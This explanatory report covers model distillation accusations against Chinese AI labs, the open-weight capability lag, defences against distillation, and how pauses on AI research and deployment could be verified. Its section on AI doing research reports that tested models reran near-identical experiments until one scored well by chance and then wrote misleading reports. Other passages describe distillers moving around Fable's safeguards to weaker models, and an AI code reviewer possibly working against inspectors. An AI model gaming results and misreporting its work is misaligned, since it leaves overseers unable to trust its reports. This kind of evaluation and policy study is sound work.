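Distillation passes on some abilities better than others. The 7-billion-weight student scored 55.5% on AIME, well above the 39.2% scored by V3, DeepSeek's full-sized ordinary assistant. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the student scored 49.1%, below V3's 59.1%. Small models have less room to store facts. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models also often do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge. On everyday requests the difference can be hard to notice. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

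Benchmarks may also make distilled models look better than they are, because developers can choose training examples that resemble well-known tests. Private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, are a better guide to performance on unfamiliar tasks. *How far behind are open models* compares open-weight and closed models on eight private and nine public benchmarks. Open models trailed by 8 to 10 months on the private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months on the public ones. The larger gap on private benchmarks is consistent with copied ability transferring poorly, but it could also arise without distillation, because developers can tune any model to public tests.

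The strongest teacher model doesn't always produce the best student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that teachers with 235 billion and 671 billion weights often produced worse students than a teacher with 32 billion. R1 also often failed to produce strong results with a student of only 3 billion weights. A student may be unable to follow reasoning too far from what it could produce itself, so a competitor with access to the world's best model still has to find out what its own model can learn from it.

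### The accusations against Chinese developers

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models. Google said one campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests.

Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, has published the most detailed figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gave much larger numbers and named more companies.

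OpenAI published its own accusation of distillation on 30 September. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity, but was unsure whether all the activity was related.

| Accuser and date | Accused | Period | Volume | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million exchanges | About 24,000 for all three companies |
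| | Moonshot | Not stated | Over 3.4 million | |
| | DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 | |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |
| | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |
| | Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
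| | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Moonshot, for part of the activity | 24 and 25 July 2026 | 16,000 prompts | 4,000 users, rising to 15,000 by 28 July |

The totals cover different periods, so they don't reliably show who was most active. Moonshot's total is about twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average was more than three times as high. The legal publication Lawfare reported an earlier Anthropic count of 28.8 million exchanges by people affiliated with Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two counts can't be added.

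The US government has made stronger claims than the companies. *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes distillation as the core of six Chinese firms' development strategy and says their government probably knows about it.

Some of the dates in the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and R1 had already come out that January. DeepSeek could have used the two models to train later versions of V3, but not in the period the agencies give.

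The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Nathan Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably came too late to affect Kimi K3. Anthropic described only one distillation case involving Fable or its more powerful Mythos models, and named Z.ai as the company that had tried to distil Fable.

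### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claims about Kimi K3 as lacking "any actual evidence". It also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. CSET points out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries.

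In Chinese state media, Tian Feng, a former research dean at the AI company SenseTime, called Anthropic's distillation accusations a way to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime of training on conversations with Claude that the company had bought from data vendors.

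Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that independent researchers also questioned the evidence about Kimi K3. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Two months later, OpenAI blamed people linked to Moonshot but cited no technical evidence that they were responsible.

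Outsiders can't check any of these figures, because only the accusers have the logs. Anthropic has described the kinds of evidence it used for its February attributions, such as network addresses, account records and reports from other companies. But it also competes with the firms it accuses and supports tighter export controls. The volumes are probably a better measure of how much text left Anthropic's servers than of how much anyone learned from it.

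### How much distillation explains

An exchange with Claude doesn't necessarily become a training example. Lambert writes that fine-tuning sets for reasoning have contained about a million prompts, so Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would fill about 150 such sets. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, and that Z.ai used it to grade answers and clean data. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation as routine processing of data that a lab already has. Distillation can still bring large gains to a lab that has no training pipeline of its own.

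Epoch AI has made the most careful attempt to estimate the overall effect. By its calculations, distilling R1 into Qwen models raised GPQA scores as much as using several times the pre-training compute would have. For MATH scores, the equivalent was hundreds of times the compute or more. The large difference suggests that neither test is a good measure of general ability. Looking at wider sets of benchmarks, Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably lets a lab reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap without closing it. Its researchers call this a weak guess based on patchy evidence.

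Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important. It mainly gives a model its first examples of how to reason, and the developer still has to generate and filter more data and do a lot of reinforcement learning afterwards. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that distillation helps but thinks it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, mostly for independent labs.

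Anthropic reports that it found significant gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, but it gives no figures. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese firms' strategy goes well beyond the public evidence. The independent estimates suggest distillation is a useful shortcut for labs that can already do most of the other work.

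### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first scored as well as the best open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such estimates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on cyber tasks. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb, uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks.

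| Source and date | What the models did | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | A broad index | 2 to 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | A different broad index | 4 months on average |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
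| *How far behind are open models*, undated | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Whether the lag is shrinking depends on the measure. Epoch AI put it at about three months in October 2025 and four months in 2026, while AISI found that the gap in cyber ability had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months. Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability when the leading models improve quickly. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber tasks at release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

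These estimates describe Chinese developers only roughly. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but Alibaba keeps some of its models closed, and OpenAI has published open weights. Dan Wang estimates six to nine months for the leading Chinese labs, which is towards the upper end of the range. All the figures compare released models, so they leave out any stronger unreleased ones.

The lag alone isn't enough to work out how much distillation contributes, because followers also read published research and hire people who know how leading labs work. They can copy some things without access to a model. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other labs built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Just knowing that the idea worked helped them. Epoch AI also mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold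 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

Talent and research move in both directions between American and Chinese labs. DeepSeek trained R1 with a method it invented, which compares groups of attempts, and American labs can read its papers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Anthropic also spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI suspects that the capability gap has stayed fairly steady because the compute gap has too. If so, chip access could affect the capability gap more than distillation does.

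### What followers could do during a pause

If the leading companies stopped training but kept selling access to their models, those models would stop improving, and competitors could take as long as they needed to collect answers from them. If distillation were worth a factor of three in compute, a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute would perform more like one with 30%. It could close some of the remaining gap with its own research. MIRI estimated that the nearest Chinese company would take around six months to catch up.

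It is less clear whether followers could then overtake the leaders, because distillation trains a student to imitate its teacher, including the teacher's mistakes. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) measured this in small models that classify sprays of particles from physics experiments. In cases where a student trained alone did better than the teacher, distillation pulled the student towards the teacher's mistakes, but overall it removed many more mistakes than it added.

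*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) found a similar limit in very small language models that wrote summaries. On a quality checklist, the two teachers scored 88.6 and 68.8, and their students scored 75.1 and 56.9. Each student scored below its teacher, and the weaker teacher's student was hardly better than an untrained one.

Developers can do more than copy, though. If they can check answers automatically, they can keep only the correct ones. Suppose a teacher solves a certain problem 30% of the time. In 16 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is:

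1 − 0.7¹⁶ ≈ 0.997, or 99.7%

A student model trained only on its teacher's correct solutions might solve similar problems more reliably than the teacher. Developers can also use several teachers with different strengths, or train the student further with reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek found significantly improved its distilled models. Epoch AI argues that a lab can overtake the leaders only through its own innovations, but that catching up first makes this easier. If a pause bound the leaders but left followers free to run large reinforcement learning jobs, the followers could therefore narrow the gap and might even overtake the leaders.

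If the pause also bound the followers, distillation would matter less, because they couldn't lawfully use large training runs to build on what they had copied. Small student models would still spread existing abilities to more people. Inspectors would be unlikely to detect the training, so they would depend on the company that owned the teacher model to notice unusual requests.

### Controlling access to the teacher

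Identity checks make it harder to open large numbers of accounts. Anthropic can require users to prove who they are when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans those who don't. Bans alone have had little lasting effect. The online journal Just Security reports that other accounts replaced banned ones within hours. An identity check also applies only to the person who opens the account, and the answers may end up with someone else. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes sales of other people's conversations as harder to stop than direct access.

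Usage limits work best against heavy users. At its peak, the activity that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba averaged about 860 exchanges per account per day, which a limit could have reduced. But the prompts that OpenAI counted over two days in July averaged four per user, far fewer than many ordinary customers send. Limits also can't do much about work like s1, which needed only 1,000 examples.

Companies can make each answer less useful for distillation by hiding the model's reasoning or showing only a summary. *The Distillation Game* found that student models learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, but still learned something. Hiding the reasoning is also technically difficult. Anthropic reports that outsiders recovered reasoning it had meant to protect, as does OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, and both companies have since strengthened their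 systems. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, but honest customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers too.

Restrictions on particular abilities have had some success. According to Anthropic, Z.ai gave up trying to distil Fable's cyber skills because of the model's safeguards, then turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model with weaker safeguards. A company that protects its own model may therefore only divert distillers to other models, unless other companies adopt similar safeguards.

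The law offers limited protection against distillation. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers trade secret claims weak because anyone with an account can get ordinary outputs. A company would have a better case if distillers had obtained full private reasoning or token probabilities. Distillation can also breach a company's terms of service, but an American court judgment may be hard to enforce against a firm in China. The United States could impose sanctions without going to court, but China has threatened countermeasures, and sanctions might make its government less willing to negotiate a joint pause.

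The surest way to protect a model from distillation is to keep it from the public. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected users. Withdrawing a model already on sale would achieve less, because competitors would keep the answers they had saved. They could also learn from open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw and which provide the full output probabilities that closed models hide.

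## Can research into better algorithms be paused?

A compute threshold becomes less effective as researchers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, so some proposals would restrict that research too. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues that companies barred from building data centres would put the money and talent into better algorithms. MIRI's draft treaty would outlaw research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. Research into better ways to train models across scattered sites could fall into the second group.

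### What the research involves

An algorithm here means any part of the method that turns data and computation into a model. Researchers might change the layout of a model's calculations, the rule for adjusting its weights, or how engineers divide the work among chips. FlashAttention, for example, reorganises a common calculation so that chips spend less time moving data, while the result stays mathematically the same.

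Researchers first test ideas for better algorithms on small models. From outside, this is hard to distinguish from other office work that uses a few chips. Researchers have good reason to keep code, logs and notes, because the work is hard to do from memory. Searching the right computer could therefore reveal a lot, but inspectors would first need to know whose computer to search.

### How little compute an invention can take

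*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it added up the computation used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it, and estimated the combined speed of the chips that ran them. The table gives some examples, counting 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as one H100, as Barnett does.

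| Innovation | What it does | Total FLOP | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | The design behind nearly all language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | Less than 0.1 |
| AdamW, 2017 | A rule for adjusting weights | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 |
| ZeRO, 2019 | Divides the memory needed for training among chips | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Speeds up a common calculation | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
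| Chinchilla, 2022 | Shows how to balance model size and data | 1.05 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| Multi-head latent attention, 2024 | Reduces the memory a model needs to generate text | 1.56 × 10²³ | Unknown |

Developers could have made about half of the 36 innovations with no more than eight H100s. Half would also have been possible under a cap of about 10²¹ FLOP, roughly the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Eight H100s can perform that much computation in under four days, and MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone own 16 without registering them. A single H100 could repeat all the experiments in the original Transformer paper in a little over a day.

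MIRI's draft would start monitoring training runs at 10²² FLOP. Of the 36 innovations Barnett studied, 24 each took less than that, counting every run in the original paper. A quarter took almost no computation, because they produce the same mathematical result faster and the researchers mainly had to measure the speed. Some of these needed many chips at once, as ZeRO did, so a hardware cap would stop them even though a FLOP cap would not. They mostly help people who run large clusters, so they would matter less during a pause on large training runs.

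Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so each innovation took more compute than they show. But researchers under a cap could use their chips more carefully or run them for longer. The catalogue also covers only pre-training methods in two openly documented families of models, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and anything the leading American companies kept secret.

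Caps on computation may matter more in future. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the total used per innovation has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that trend continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP, which is MIRI's limit for a single training run, and use about 1,000 H100s.

### Inventions that pay off only at scale

A small experiment may not show how valuable an idea is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tries to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. The improvements they tested together gave less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from published research still brought the total to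 less than a hundredfold.

Much of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The researchers compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation, and to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, they estimated a 352-fold gain from the move to Transformers. They credited another 3.7-fold gain to the Chinchilla method of balancing model size and data, and 2.6-fold to everything else:

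352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Gains multiply, so the researchers used logarithms to compare their shares. The two largest account for:

(ln 352 + ln 3.7) ÷ ln 3,400 ≈ 88%

On this evidence, a secret group with a few chips would benefit much less from new algorithms than the historical average suggests. It might also fail to recognise a good idea, because an algorithm that helps in large runs could help little, or even hurt, in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on compute to slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

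However, the largest model in their own experiments had only 29 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, so the 352-fold figure is a very long extrapolation. Their total is also smaller than the original 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.

The two studies are compatible. The Transformer became far more valuable at scale, but it was already better than earlier designs in small experiments, and its inventors found it with eight chips that were much slower than today's. Chinchilla is a better example of research that needs a lot of hardware. Its experiments would occupy 100 H100s for about a month. A cluster of that size is well above MIRI's registration limit, but it draws only about 0.1 megawatts, so satellites wouldn't find it. Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing this kind of research only if they already knew where the chips were.

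Researchers might also change direction during a pause. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the field may have developed algorithms that favour large runs because companies were buying more compute every year. If a treaty stopped that growth, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that help small runs. DeepSeek-V3 shows how much efficiency can matter. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), it took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while a Llama model that performed no better took 30.8 million on better chips. But DeepSeek needed compute to achieve this efficiency, since three of its innovations in Barnett's catalogue each took more than 10²³ FLOP to develop.

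### Twenty-eight ways to check

If hardware limits can't stop the research, governments would have to check what researchers are doing. Aaron Scher of MIRI lists 28 possible ways to do this in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, but he doesn't decide which research a treaty should ban.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Small, loyal teams |
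| Declared organisations | 12 | Code review, resident auditors, advance approval of research plans, signed statements from staff | Work done elsewhere |
| Known chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, monitoring of what models are asked to do | Chips nobody has declared |
| Spread of capable models and methods | 3 | Limits on training models that can do AI research, tighter security for weights and algorithms | Whatever has already leaked |

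Governments could use some of these methods now, such as interviewing researchers or requiring several employees at each company to sign statements that no forbidden work is under way. Others, such as proving which data went into a model, need more research. Scher also includes lie detectors. Scientists have not found them reliable for screening, but Scher argues that even a weak signal could prompt a closer look.

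### Rewards for whistleblowers

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best ways to find covert projects. A whistleblower programme would need anonymous channels, protection from retaliation and a strong reason to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. For someone reporting their own government, asylum for the whole family might be worth more than money.

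Verifying a pause on algorithm research would mean watching fairly few people, perhaps the tens of thousands with the skills to advance the leading models. Estimates of their number range from thousands to tens of millions, depending on who is included. Inspectors could interview the most relevant researchers, with a representative of each researcher's own country present to prevent abuse.

This would work best against a project with many staff and suppliers. Three researchers with eight chips might all want the project to succeed, but they would struggle to test their ideas at scale, so they would eventually need more people or access to somebody else's chips.

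### Automated code review

At companies that have declared themselves, an AI system could read all code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only suspected violations. Inspectors might learn that a file contained a new training algorithm without seeing the algorithm. Many programmers already use AI tools to look for bugs and security flaws, and developers could adapt some of these for this purpose.

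A research project usually involves many changes to the code, which gives the reviewer many chances. Suppose that it had only a 10% chance of recognising each of 40 forbidden changes. If the chances were independent, it would catch at least one with probability:

1 − 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.985, or 98.5%

The reviewer's checks would not be fully independent, because a disguise that fools the reviewer once may fool it again. False alarms would also add up. If a company made 10,000 harmless changes a day and the reviewer wrongly flagged one in 200, people would have to look at 50 false alarms a day.

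Inspectors would also need proof that the company had submitted all its code, and that the reviewing model was competent and not working against them. A researcher could still do the forbidden work on a private computer. For the most sensitive organisations, Scher suggests secure offices where staff can't bring their own devices, which would be a drastic change for most AI companies.

### Resident auditors

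Verification bodies could also station staff inside leading AI companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and American meat producers can't slaughter animals unless a government inspector is on site.

An auditor who attends meetings and talks to staff every day can notice things that never appear in code, such as a team that has stopped explaining its work. But while a reactor inspector can compare instrument readings with written safety limits, an AI auditor would have to judge whether an experiment was leading toward forbidden research, and few people outside the companies could do that well. A foreign auditor could also take home the ideas the treaty was meant to keep from spreading.

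### Checking large runs for unknown methods

Another check comes when someone tries to use a discovery. MIRI's draft already limits monitored training runs to approved methods. Reviewers, probably using automated tools, would check that every algorithm in the developer's code was either known before the treaty or irrelevant to frontier AI.

A secret team might find a promising method on a small cluster. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the team may need far more compute to confirm that the method works and to get most of the benefit. Most of the world's large clusters would be under inspection, so the team would have to either reveal the method or do without those clusters. Reviewers would not need to know who invented the method or where.

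This check is less intrusive than monitoring thousands of researchers, and it focuses on the discoveries most likely to matter. But it can't stop a government that has enough hidden chips to both develop a method and use it. Scher calls secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying a research ban.

### What a ban might achieve

Most companies and researchers obey the law even when the chance of getting caught is small, and investors would leave a field that had become illegal. Scher informally guesses that a ban would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. The figure isn't based on measurements, and the paper calls it speculative.

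Even if the guess were right, progress might not slow in proportion. If it did, and researchers had been cutting the computation needed threefold a year, the yearly factor with a tenth of the effort would be:

3⁰·¹ ≈ 1.12

A threefold improvement would then take ten years instead of one. But the remaining tenth would probably include state projects with money, chips and some of the best researchers, and those projects might start with the most promising ideas.

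AI Futures Project's Plan A would instead make all research public. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) helps assess this choice by modeling how a country that is behind catches up. The country advances through its own research and by absorbing what the leader knows, which closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month. A follower that starts six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's knowledge. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

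Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that broke the agreement after two years would catch up in less than six months. Restricting either the follower's research or the flow of knowledge would give the other side more time to respond. Public research would shorten that time, but it might make monitoring cheaper. In Gan's main example, cooperation remains worthwhile for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures assume, among other things, that compute doubles every six months, so they illustrate the trade-off and don't predict how long a real pause would last.

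### When AI does the research

Checks on people would lose much of their value if a covert project could use AI instead of researchers. The project would need only chips and the weights of a capable model, and it would have no researchers who might report it to the authorities out of fear or for a reward.

The leading companies are trying to build such systems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic says that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about research direction between major breakthroughs. IFP cites a simple forecast by METR, a research organisation, that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032.

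AI models showed less ability to invent in independent tests in 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method.

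Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. With equal training time it achieved 15%, and Sol seems to have done this by copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, then wrote misleading reports. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still didn't match it.

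*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test. AI agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and $3,000 of model use for each project, plus chip time. They did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents dismissed promising ideas after weak experiments, failed to start again when an approach wasn't working, and used less than half of their model-use budget. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, which may have influenced them, and two projects are a small sample.

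AI does much better when it has a clear score to improve. IFP describes a safety research project in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar amount of time. Such work can require very little hardware. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) tested whether models could shorten the training of an image classifier on a single Nvidia A100. Even the 3,000 chip-hours in Epoch AI's test would take about eight days on 16 chips, the most that MIRI's treaty would leave unregistered.

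For now, then, a covert project would need skilled people to choose research directions and check whether the AI's results were real, and those people could report the project. Owen and Bye warn that this may change quickly, since recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

Inference-only verification would not solve this problem, because a permitted model could still design new algorithms. Inspectors would have to monitor the model's inputs and outputs. AI companies already scan conversations for dangerous requests, so scanning for AI research too would be fairly easy, but proving to a rival state that the scan covered every conversation would be much harder. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

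Scher also suggests preventing the development of models that can do AI research. A treaty might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require models to score low on tests of research skill. However, existing tests can't establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, and these limits would also make models worse at ordinary programming. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that governments should act before such models exist, because afterwards they would have to control how models are used as well as how they are trained.

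### Precedents from nuclear and chemical weapons

Scientists have restricted their own research before. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how the physicist Leo Szilard and others withheld findings that might have helped Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

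After the war, the United States passed the Atomic Energy Act, which classifies information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. This principle is known as "born secret". A similar law for AI could forbid researchers to publish methods that make powerful models cheaper to train.

These precedents mainly concern the spread of knowledge. The American government kept designing nuclear weapons in secret, while a pause would also have to stop the research itself. Physical obstacles also reinforced nuclear secrecy, since a country that knows how to build a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium. Chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but far more people already own them.

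The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to what a research ban would need. Its inspectors can interview staff and examine records, and member states can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspected state can't refuse, although no member has ever demanded such an inspection. But chemical inspectors can test for particular substances, whereas an inspector who finds unfamiliar AI code has to work out what it might be good for.

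In the United States, secrecy rules for AI research would face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the rules as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone has heard it. The government would then have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program, and a district court agreed that the rules restricted his freedom of expression. The Supreme Court never ruled on the case, so the law on software remains unsettled. A ban on secretly running forbidden experiments might be easier to defend than a ban on publishing ideas.

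### Where the boundary would run

A research ban needs to define what it prohibits in terms that scientists can follow. This is difficult because the same algorithm can have many uses. FlashAttention, for example, makes a leading language model cheaper to train, but it can do the same for a medical model. A ban on every general improvement in efficiency would stop much of computer science, while companies could evade a ban on work intended to produce superintelligence by describing almost any project as something else.

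Governments could ask researchers to submit plans for review, as hospitals do for trials on people. This would reduce accidental violations and make deliberate ones harder to excuse. But nobody can reliably predict where an experiment will lead, so reviewers afraid of approving the next Transformer might reject a lot of harmless work.

Safety research would suffer too, because it overlaps with capability research, as it does in post-training. For example, researchers who study how dangerous abilities arise may have to produce them in small models. The case for a long pause depends on researchers using the time to make AI safe, but that work could slow down along with capability research if every safety experiment needed approval from both Washington and Beijing.

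### Surveillance and repression

A serious effort to enforce a ban on algorithm research could involve informants, searches, monitored computers and restrictions on publishing. Scher warns that governments could use the same tools to carry out political repression, suppress legitimate research or steal secrets. IFP advises American policymakers not to create a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

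MIRI's researchers accept that parts of their plan could serve authoritarian ends, but they think the alternative is worse, because a handful of people might control superintelligence. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. These replies are persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is likely fairly soon. Someone who doubts that would be accepting a new surveillance system to prevent something that might never happen.

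*Why a research ban?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports a ban on the grounds that one more breakthrough could put superintelligence within reach of ordinary computers, but concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking. Governments would have to decide how far to pursue people who work on forbidden ideas with a notebook or a home computer. If they concentrated on declared companies and large training runs, they would miss some discoveries, but most researchers could work without an inspector reading their notes.

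## Can deployment be paused?

Deployment is the use of a trained model by the public, chosen customers or the company's own staff. Governments have much more practice at stopping deployment than at stopping training or research. Italy's data protection authority cut off ChatGPT across the country in 2023, and in June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide. Neither measure stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from training new models.

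### Four kinds of deployment

A company that releases a model to the public usually keeps the weights on its own servers and lets anyone with an account send requests. It can also limit access to selected customers or its own staff. Publishing the weights, by contrast, gives other people the model itself.

| Kind of deployment | Can outsiders see it? | Can anyone stop it? | What continues if it stops |
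|---|---|---|---|
| Public release of a hosted model | Yes, by trying to use it | Yes, the company can switch it off the same day | Training, research and internal use |
| Access for selected customers | Partly, through announcements and the customers | Yes, the company can close the accounts | Training, research and internal use |
| Internal deployment | Only with access to company records or staff | Managers can, but governments have few legal powers | Training, and research with people and older models |
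| Publication of weights | Yes, anyone can find the file | Only before publication | Work on weights already published, and everything inside companies |

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said the company had no legal basis for collecting so much of this data to train its models. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company responded by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy, according to IRIS Merlin, a European bulletin on media law.

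Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April for ChatGPT to return. Among other things, the company had to explain how it used people's data in training, let them object to that use, and ask users their age. None of the conditions limited what the model could do. The Hill's *OpenAI* (2023) reported that ChatGPT was available again on 28 April, 29 days after the original order.

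The order removed one product from one country. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that Italians could still use Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology. Some people also got around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose significantly in Italy after the ban.

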